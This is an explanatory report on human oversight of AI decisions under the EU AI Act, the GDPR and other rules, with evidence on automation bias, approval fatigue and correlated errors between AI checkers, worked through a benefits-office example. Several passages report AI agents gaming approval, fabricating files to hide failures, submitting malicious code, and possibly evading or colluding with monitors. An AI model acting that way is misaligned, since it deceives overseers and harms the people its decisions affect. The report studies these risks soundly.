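This is one user's comment and has no official standing, but parts of the Act support it. Article 14 counts measures that the provider builds into the system as oversight measures. Recital 73 gives the example of "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*). A rule that blocks any payment above the legal maximum would probably qualify.

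Wehrung and Wojdyło therefore hold similar views, since Wehrung's supervisors exist to keep human oversight working. If a second system queries 440 files and a caseworker decides them, both should accept this, at least where the other decisions can be undone. If a third system decides the 440 files instead, the director is the only human overseer left. Wojdyło thinks a human in command might be enough for the "stop" button, but not where a wrong decision can't be undone, because the director wouldn't know which decision to stop.

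Another participant, Mototsugu Shiraki, pointed out that automated monitoring can confirm that a caseworker opened a file and approved it, but can't recover her reasons if nobody recorded them at the time. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a claimant appeals after eight months, the office may have deleted the log, and the log may never have contained the caseworker's reasons.

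### Guidance and standards

The Commission has promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on deployers' duties, but by May 2026 it had published only the draft on classification. National authorities have begun to issue their own guidance. For example, the *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a section on each paragraph of Article 14.

Technical standards would matter more to a company that wants certainty, because EU law presumes that a system meets a requirement if it follows an officially recognised standard covering that requirement. In 2025, Langer, Lazar and Baum reported in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were working on a framework for trustworthy AI, and that the international bodies ISO and IEC were developing a standard on human oversight,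 ISO/IEC 42105. They warned that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if an organisation justifies it afterwards.

They expect tests of compliance to fall between a checklist and an experiment that counts how many wrong outputs an overseer notices and corrects. An experiment measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs specialists, and its results may not apply in another office. It is also unclear whether to repeat it after every software update or change of staff. The three suggest using an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result.

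The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises AI in the EU's own institutions, seems unlikely to accept a human's signature alone as oversight. Its *TechDispatch* (2025) warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, and that organisations must structure oversight carefully around the limitations of both the system and the people using it.

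### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR already applies to the office. Article 22(1), reproduced in SafeAIPro's *AI human oversight*, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such effects.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may decide by machine alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards, which under recital 71 should include human intervention.

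By default, the GDPR requires a human to take part in the decision. Under the exceptions, it mostly gives the person affected a right to ask for human involvement. If parliament has authorised automated benefit decisions, a benefits office can let the system refuse 3,000 claims and have caseworkers review those whose claimants object. Without such a law or the claimants' consent, a caseworker must play a real part in every refusal.

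An organisation might try to escape Article 22 by having a person sign off on the system's decisions. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews cites the policy researcher Cornelia Kutterer, who notes that the GDPR requires a "meaningful" level of involvement. The word comes from guidelines by Europe's data-protection authorities, which exclude token gestures and call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The caseworker who clicks "confirm" 10,000 times would therefore probably leave the office in breach.

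The Court of Justice closed a related loophole in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for information about the score, but it replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have done so because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't object.

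Corrêa and colleagues read the judgment, together with an earlier one on airline passenger records, as linking human intervention to the fairness of a decision. More immediately for the benefits office, if caseworkers follow the software's recommendation in nearly every case, a court could well treat the recommendation as the decision, even though a person signs the letter.

### The United Kingdom after 2025

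The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions about people by machine alone, with no human review beforehand. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Stricter conditions apply when a decision relies on sensitive data, such as health information. A British benefits office could let its system refuse claims because of income and then review the files of claimants who object. To automate disability claims in the same way, it would need either the claimant's explicit consent or a legal basis together with a substantial public interest.

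The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". An office whose caseworkers rubber-stamp decisions therefore still owes claimants these safeguards, but it doesn't have to provide real review unless a claimant asks.

### Weapons

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

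The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force. This doesn't mean that a person must control each shot, though people often read it that way. A US government paper of 2018 explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the judgement can concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it doesn't ban such weapons. Senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before the military fields them, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in urgent cases. A weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator.

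The directive therefore doesn't require a person to review each strike, or give the target a right to request a review. Senior officials review the weapon, and commanders answer for how they use it, which is close to having a human in command. The equivalent for the benefits office would be for the ministry to approve the software twice, then let it decide claims automatically within limits that the director sets. A court applying the GDPR would require more than that for a refused claim, unless a law authorised the arrangement and gave claimants suitable safeguards. The directive is also easier to change than a statute, because the Secretary of Defense can revise it without a vote in Congress, but has to notify the defence committees within 30 days.

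## How well people catch AI errors

European law gives people the power to overrule the benefits office's system. This helps claimants only if the people who overrule it correct more decisions than they make worse.

### The break-even point

Suppose the system gets a share e of its N decisions wrong. The caseworkers who review them catch a share c of the errors, and wrongly overturn a share f of the correct decisions. They remove N·e·c errors and add N·(1 − e)·f new ones, so review lowers the total only if

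e·c > (1 − e)·f

In the benefits office, N is 10,000 and e is 5%, so the system makes 500 errors. If f is 3%, the caseworkers turn 285 of the 9,500 correct decisions into errors. If they catch 40% of the system's errors, 300 remain and the total rises to 585. If they catch 70%, 150 remain and the total falls to 435. If they catch 57%, the total stays at 500, because they correct 285 errors and add 285.

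A small f does so much damage because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so it matters a great deal which files the caseworkers read. In an earlier example, 300 of the 500 errors fell on the 1,000 claims from self-employed people. A caseworker who reviews only those claims corrects as many decisions as she spoils if she catches 7% of the errors. If she catches 40%, she corrects 120 errors and adds 21, and the office's total falls from 500 to 401. The other 9,000 claims contain only 200 errors, and at the same f she would spoil 264 correct decisions while looking for them.

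Review also becomes harder to justify as the system improves. If the system gets only 2% of 10,000 claims wrong and caseworkers still overturn 3% of its correct decisions, they introduce 294 errors and can fix at most 200. Even if they catch 70% of the system's errors, they add more errors than they fix unless they overturn fewer than about 1.4% of its correct decisions.

The formula counts all errors as equally bad, but an office may consider some worse than others. Suppose its caseworkers reverse 100 wrong refusals and also grant 200 claims that the law excludes. The number of errors rises by 100, but a director who thinks a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong payment would call the review a success.

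### Automation bias

Experiments in other jobs give some idea of how large c and f might be. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that look for security flaws, describes two kinds of error that researchers attribute to automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. In the benefits office, a caseworker makes an error of commission if she confirms a refusal that is wrong because the system misread a payslip, and an error of omission if she overlooks a forged payslip because the system raised no alarm.

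Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with an AI suggestion beside each scan, and deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Caseworkers who did as well as the very experienced radiologists would have a c of about 46%, and would reduce the office's errors only if they spoiled fewer than 2.4% of the correct decisions. The comparison is rough, because rating a scan on a scale differs from granting or refusing a claim, but the experiment suggests that even long experience gives limited protection against wrong AI suggestions.

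Some of those failures may not be automation bias, since radiologists also misread some scans unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure that counts only cases in which someone first judged correctly and then changed their mind after seeing a wrong output. Suppose a caseworker decides 85 of 100 tricky claims correctly on her own, but only 50 after seeing wrong advice on all of them. If the advice never led her to correct a mistake, it accounts for 35 of her 50 errors, and she would have made the other 15 anyway.

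People also reject correct AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), researchers gave AI advice to people at the US Military Academy at West Point and to members of the general public. Participants followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other, much less often than the radiologists did. But in both samples, they rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Hiring such reviewers could increase an office's errors, because most of the advice they rejected would be correct.

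In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. An office is therefore likely to get fewer corrections if its software lets a caseworker confirm a refusal with one click but requires a written justification to overturn it. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed evidence on the effect of time pressure. People also show automation bias when they have only one task to do, perhaps because the output is hard to verify.

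Explanations can make people rely on an AI system more, but according to *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the system explains a refusal by pointing to a payslip that shows €2,400, the caseworker can look at the payslip, but she has little to check if it explains that the claimant's income pattern resembles that of ineligible people. The EDPS's TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand.

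### People with AI against AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average performance, in standard deviations.

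Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was better at the task alone. The combination beat both where people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a plausible hypothesis. If it is right, an office that buys a system because it decides claims better than its staff should expect those staff to be worse at judging when to trust it.

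In more than 95% of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as the caseworker does. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

Losses have also appeared in experiments on generative AI, although earlier evidence suggested they might be limited to older systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis showed no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis with experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Their automated pipeline, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the results, produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In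 the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI by itself, people with AI again did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

Two largely separate bodies of research agree, which is good evidence that the problem isn't limited to older systems. The −0.35 figure is less useful to a particular office because results varied widely between experiments, and the outcomes included speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, and acknowledge that their agents may have missed studies or extracted wrong numbers.

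The right comparison also depends on whether the law requires a person to decide each claim. If it does, the office is comparing a caseworker with AI to a caseworker without it, and the evidence favours giving her the AI. If the system may decide, the office is comparing the system with a reviewer to the system alone, and the evidence suggests that adding a reviewer will often make the results worse. The office won't know which of the two works better on its own claims until it has tested both.

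Some combinations of human and AI beat either one alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order after seeing a language model's recommendation. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the model alone and people who had only a conventional formula to help them. Demand and deliveries were the same for every method, so luck with customers can't explain the gain. People who order stock also find out fairly soon whether it sold, which helps them learn when to trust the system. A caseworker has less chance to learn this, because she seldom finds out that she wrongly confirmed a refusal unless the claimant complains.

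### Reviewers at work

Outside the laboratory, it is often easy to count the decisions people override but hard to know whether they were right to do so. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That rate could reflect rubber-stamping or good review. In the benefits office, where 5% of decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer would also confirm 95%. Caseworkers who catch 40% of the errors and spoil 3% of the correct decisions would change 485 of 10,000 decisions, so they would confirm about 95% too, but they would leave 585 errors where the perfect reviewer would leave none. An agreement rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how good a review is.

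Investigators can judge human oversight better when they know how the reviewers worked. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

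From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to compare the income that welfare claimants had reported with tax records, and it often issued a debt notice when the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Such targets give even caseworkers who are good at finding errors a reason not to look for them.

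The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending to test whether reviewers filter out unfair advice. Some of them received recommendations from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. So reviewers who are attentive and free to disagree can still leave discrimination in place.

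How people use a system can also change over time. After Kentucky introduced a tool that scores defendants' risk, judges adjusted their decisions to its recommendations and later drifted back, according to Stevenson (2018), cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. An office that measures c and f in the first month may find that the same staff review quite differently by the end of the year. A high rate of overriding isn't necessarily a good sign either, since the judges Green describes overruled advice to release defendants.

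### Why attention falls as systems improve

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* discusses people who supervise automatic control systems. An organisation installs such a system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The operator can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, so can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". The operator must also do the jobs that the engineers couldn't automate, which are often the hardest.

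People find it hard to stay alert when errors are rare. If a caseworker reviews files full time, spending ten minutes on each, and the system gets 5% of them wrong, she sees a wrong decision two or three times a day. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, she sees one little more than once a week. By then she has confirmed about 200 files since the last mistake, which gives her reason to expect the next one to be right. The EDPS describes this loss of vigilance as well documented among people who supervise automatic systems.

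Professional training doesn't remove the problem. According to the World Economic Forum, pilots in classic flight-simulator studies failed to act on problems the automation had missed, or followed faulty prompts without cross-checking them. They made errors about 55% of the time in scenarios where the information they needed was in front of them. The studies tested older automation. Experimenters can also make failures more frequent than they are in real flights, which would tend to make pilots more vigilant in the simulator than in the air, because they have more reason to expect trouble.

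A better system therefore weakens the case for review in two ways, because there are fewer errors to catch and reviewers probably catch a smaller share of them. Reviewers may also overturn fewer correct decisions as they come to trust the system, so f can fall along with c. In the extreme case both are zero, and ten caseworkers confirm every decision, which does not harm claimants' results but costs the office ten salaries.

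### Approval fatigue

AI agents add a further burden because they often ask for permission while they work. Users who get too many requests stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Users are also supposed to stop the agent if it is about to do something harmful, even though they want it to finish their task.

Suppose the benefits office's agent asks permission for only two actions per claim, writing to the employer and changing the payment. That makes 20,000 requests a month, enough to fill one caseworker's entire working month at thirty seconds each. If one request in 500 is harmful, she spends more than four hours approving harmless requests for each harmful one she sees, and she has only thirty seconds to notice the harmful one.

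Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced software developers take shortcuts when they review an AI agent's work. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or when nobody wrote a test for the fault, which is when the developer's approval matters most.

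Fatigue could also affect the agents. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval, and a tired user approves requests that are confident, short and easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, training may make agents better at getting approval without making them safer. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop, which they infer from related findings and have not observed directly. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. A benefits agent that couldn't find a payroll report might invent one, and a caseworker who read only the agent's summary wouldn't know.

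People may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues give a good reason to expect this to be harder. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working. This doesn't show how large the effect of fatigue is, and part of their evidence is developers' own accounts of losing concentration.

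An office can look for signs of reviewer fatigue in its records. If caseworkers spend less time on each request while approving the same proportion, or stop spending extra time on complicated ones, they may have stopped reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people change their behaviour to suit what their employer measures. For example, a caseworker who knows she is being timed can leave a file open without reading it. Some companies have tried to avoid fatigue by asking people for approval less often, as Anthropic did when it made an automated check the default in its coding agent.

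### Loss of skill

Even an alert reviewer needs to be able to do the work she reviews. The best-known recent evidence that AI may erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the doctor worked with the AI or without it.

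The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) in the three months after. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

If a caseworker's ability to catch errors fell by the same proportion, about a fifth, c would fall from 70% to 55%. The office's total would rise from 435 errors to 510, slightly more than if nobody reviewed the decisions.

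The study has weaknesses, however. It randomized whether a doctor used AI on a given day, but not which patients came before or after AI was introduced. The later patients were somewhat younger and more of them were men. The effect remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in ways the data didn't capture. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. A review of research on clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the result as an early signal and mentions seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

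A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
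|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse once the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The trial tests for lost skill more directly than the Polish study, because the same doctors went back to working without any AI. But it is small, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Its results are also compatible with a modest loss of skill among the experienced doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls another study, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal.

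The evidence from colonoscopy is therefore mixed, and it doesn't justify the World Economic Forum's confident claim that human oversight "quietly depreciates, task by task". But caseworkers may be at greater risk of losing their skills than these doctors. A doctor who uses AI still steers the camera and watches the screen, and the doctors in Poland worked without it on some days. A caseworker who only confirms decisions may go years without deciding a claim.

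### When review works

All this research describes reviewers under particular conditions, many of which an office can change, and the simplest to change is time. The EDPS notes that some content moderators have only seconds to judge whether a post is harmful, and that the time a person needs depends on the question. It takes a moment to see that a photograph shows someone driving, and longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. Likewise, a caseworker can check a figure against a payslip in a minute, but may need half an hour to review conflicting medical letters.

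Reviewers also need authority. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Reviewers also can't do much without information of their own. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if she can "independently see into the loop". The caseworker therefore needs the payslip itself, not just the system's summary of it. An office can't assume that the system will pass unusual cases to her, either. The EDPS warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still continue unless its makers have built in a way to hand the case over. It suggests that a system for welfare claims should alert a person when income records conflict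 with what the claimant declared.

An incident from 2026 shows human review working. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, reported that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a software project and that the project's human maintainer had rejected it. A maintainer can normally read proposed code and refuse it, and he is in the loop, so the code stays out unless he accepts it. One case can't show how many harmful changes other maintainers have let through, but it counts against the view that people can't catch what capable agents do.

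A fourth condition is that the reviewer forms her own judgement before she sees the system's answer. This reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, and the EDPS suggests it for tasks that aren't urgent. Suppose the caseworkers decide all 10,000 claims unaided and get 8% wrong, the system gets 5% wrong, and the two sets of errors are independent. Both will be wrong on 40 claims, and they will disagree on 1,220, which the caseworkers then review again. If they settle 80% of these correctly, 244 errors remain. Adding the 40 shared errors gives 284, compared with 500 for the system alone. The caseworkers will do better than the system alone if they settle more than 62% of the disagreements correctly, because the system is right in 62% of them.

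Under this arrangement, deciding every claim and then rechecking the disagreements takes more than eleven caseworkers, so the system saves the office nothing. The office could reserve the method for claims where errors are common or serious. Reviewers may also dislike it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that don't make them think first, even though those systems lead them to rely too much on AI.

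Training can also help, particularly if it shows people the system's mistakes, which reduced automation bias in research cited by the EDPS. Airport screeners also practice while they work. Threat Image Projection software inserts pictures of fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. Screeners therefore see threats more often than they would in real passengers' bags alone, which makes it easier to stay alert.

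A benefits office could do the same with planted errors, and the share its caseworkers catch would be its estimate of c. To estimate f, it would have to ask experienced staff to recheck a sample of the decisions the caseworkers overturned. It would use that sample to estimate how many of all the overturned decisions had been correct, then divide that number by the number of correct decisions the caseworkers had reviewed.

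## How well machines catch each other's errors

The shares c and f describe how well a machine reviews decisions, just as they do for a caseworker. Suppose a second AI system catches 95% of the errors that the benefits office plants in old files. The office still needs to know how many of its own system's 500 errors the second system would miss. If both systems tend to go wrong on the same claims, the second will miss far more than 5% of them.

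### Errors that get past both systems

Suppose one system, the decider, decides claims, and another, the checker, decides them all again. For any one claim, let b be the chance that the decider gets it wrong, and t the chance that the checker does. Both might be 1% for someone with one employer and a clear payslip, and 40% for someone with six part-time jobs and a foreign pension. If the systems have nothing in common except the claim, the chance that both get it wrong is b·t. Averaging b·t over all claims gives the chance that both get a randomly chosen claim wrong, written E[b·t].

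The simpler calculation multiplies the two overall error rates, which gives E[b]·E[t]. By definition, the difference between the two results is the covariance of b and t:

chance that both are wrong = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive if claims with a high b tend to have a high t, and negative if claims that are hard for the decider tend to be easy for the checker. It can't be negative if b and t both rise with the difficulty of the claim. Ghanem applies the formula to AI models that write and test software. The formula goes back to Eckhardt and Lee, who studied programs written by people. They saw that some inputs are hard for everyone, so the covariance can be positive even if the programmers work separately.

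Suppose each system gets 41% of the hardest tenth of claims wrong and 1% of the rest.

| Claims | Number | Each system's error rate | Wrong in both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tenth | 1,000 | 41% | 168 |
| All others | 9,000 | 1% | 1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5% | 169 |

Each system makes 500 errors, as before. If they failed independently, they would share 25 errors. They share 169 because the covariance between their errors, 0.0144, adds 144 shared errors. The checker therefore catches 331 of the decider's 500 errors, or 66%, even though it is right 95% of the time.

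The office might not notice, because the systems disagree on only 662 claims, whereas independent ones would disagree on 950, so there are fewer files to recheck. When the systems agree, they are wrong 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.3% for independent systems. Adding a third system of the same kind and following the majority would leave 369 errors, compared with 73 if the systems were independent. Voting hardly helps on the hardest claims, where the majority is still wrong 37% of the time. If each system got 60% of those claims wrong, the majority would get 65% wrong.

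The covariance depends on both systems, so a checker can work well for one decider and be useless for another. If the checker is an exact copy of the decider and always gives the same answer, it misses all 500 errors. If the two systems find different tenths of the cases difficult, the checker misses only about nine, fewer than if they erred independently. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can, in principle, make shared errors rarer than independence would.

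He also proposes measuring the problem by dividing the share of the decider's own errors that the checker misses by the share of independently planted errors that it misses. A result of 1 means that the two fail independently. In the example, the result is 34% divided by 5%, or nearly 7. An office that tests its checker only on planted errors would find the 5% miss rate but not the 34% one. An AI system that evades its monitor, or cooperates with it, could also produce shared failures that no measurement of ordinary errors would predict.

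### Programs that separate authors wrote

The best-known evidence that separately built systems fail together comes from human programmers. Some engineers had proposed running several versions of a program and following the majority, an approach called N-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Working without communicating, 27 students at two universities wrote the same program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and then Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random cases.

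*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the programs were individually extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, but limited this finding to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment" (quoted on Jack Ganssle's blog). Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

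Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't show whether very reliable systems fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 inputs and fail independently, they fail together once in 10 billion. Nobody can run enough tests to check that. The benefits office can run a useful test because its systems' errors are common. On 2,000 old claims with known answers, the two systems in the example would both be wrong about 34 times, compared with about five if their errors were independent.

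Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests. On a million further cases, 27 of the 48 never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429.

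Most of the failing programs made the same mistake in geometry. The specification asks in two places whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is far larger than needed to contain them when they lie almost in a line. Using a different company's agent often didn't prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues compared programs from different agent systems, and in 87 of the 158 pairs where both programs failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs.

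When Ron and colleagues had programs vote in every possible group of three, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. They call this strong evidence that the method is useful. But one program failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting that one program. The groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that they were failing on the same inputs. Voting therefore protects well against one unusually bad system but poorly against a mistake that most of the systems make.

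Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether programs written by language models fail independently, using 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five programming languages. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups built from a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions. Nogueira and colleagues also read the faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same underlying cause.

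If the office's three voting systems also achieved 43% of the possible gain, they would cut 500 errors to about 316. That would be useful, though far from the 73 errors that would remain with the full gain. The office might do worse, because contest problems state precisely what the program must do and benefit claims often lack such precise instructions.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

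Language models wrote the programs in these experiments, and two 2025 studies measured how much such models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues) examined questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picks.

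Models' errors overlapped more when the models came from the same company or shared an architecture. The errors of more accurate models also overlapped more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities. Using models from two suppliers is therefore weak evidence that their errors are independent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

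The 60% figure is how often two systems give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the covariance concerns how often both are wrong. A claim that can only be granted or refused has one wrong answer, so two systems that are both wrong always agree. But suppose the systems calculate housing allowances and are both wrong on the same 169 claims. If they gave the same wrong amount 60% of the time, about 101 of these errors would go unnoticed, and the other 68 would show up as mismatches. Comparing detailed answers can therefore reveal more errors than comparing verdicts.

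Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had instead picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so error may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a second office or an automated appeal will correct a first refusal.

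Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for the fact that accurate systems often agree by chance. Two independent systems that are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of claims, almost as often as the correlated pair in the benefits office, which agrees on 93.4%. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could take. For yes-or-no decisions this gives (93.4 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or about 0.3, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. They applied a version of this measure to 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

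This trend would be a problem for machine cross-checking, because an office would want to use the most capable models available. But the evidence comes from older models taking multiple-choice tests, and the overlap may be larger or smaller for the models of late 2026, or for benefit claims.

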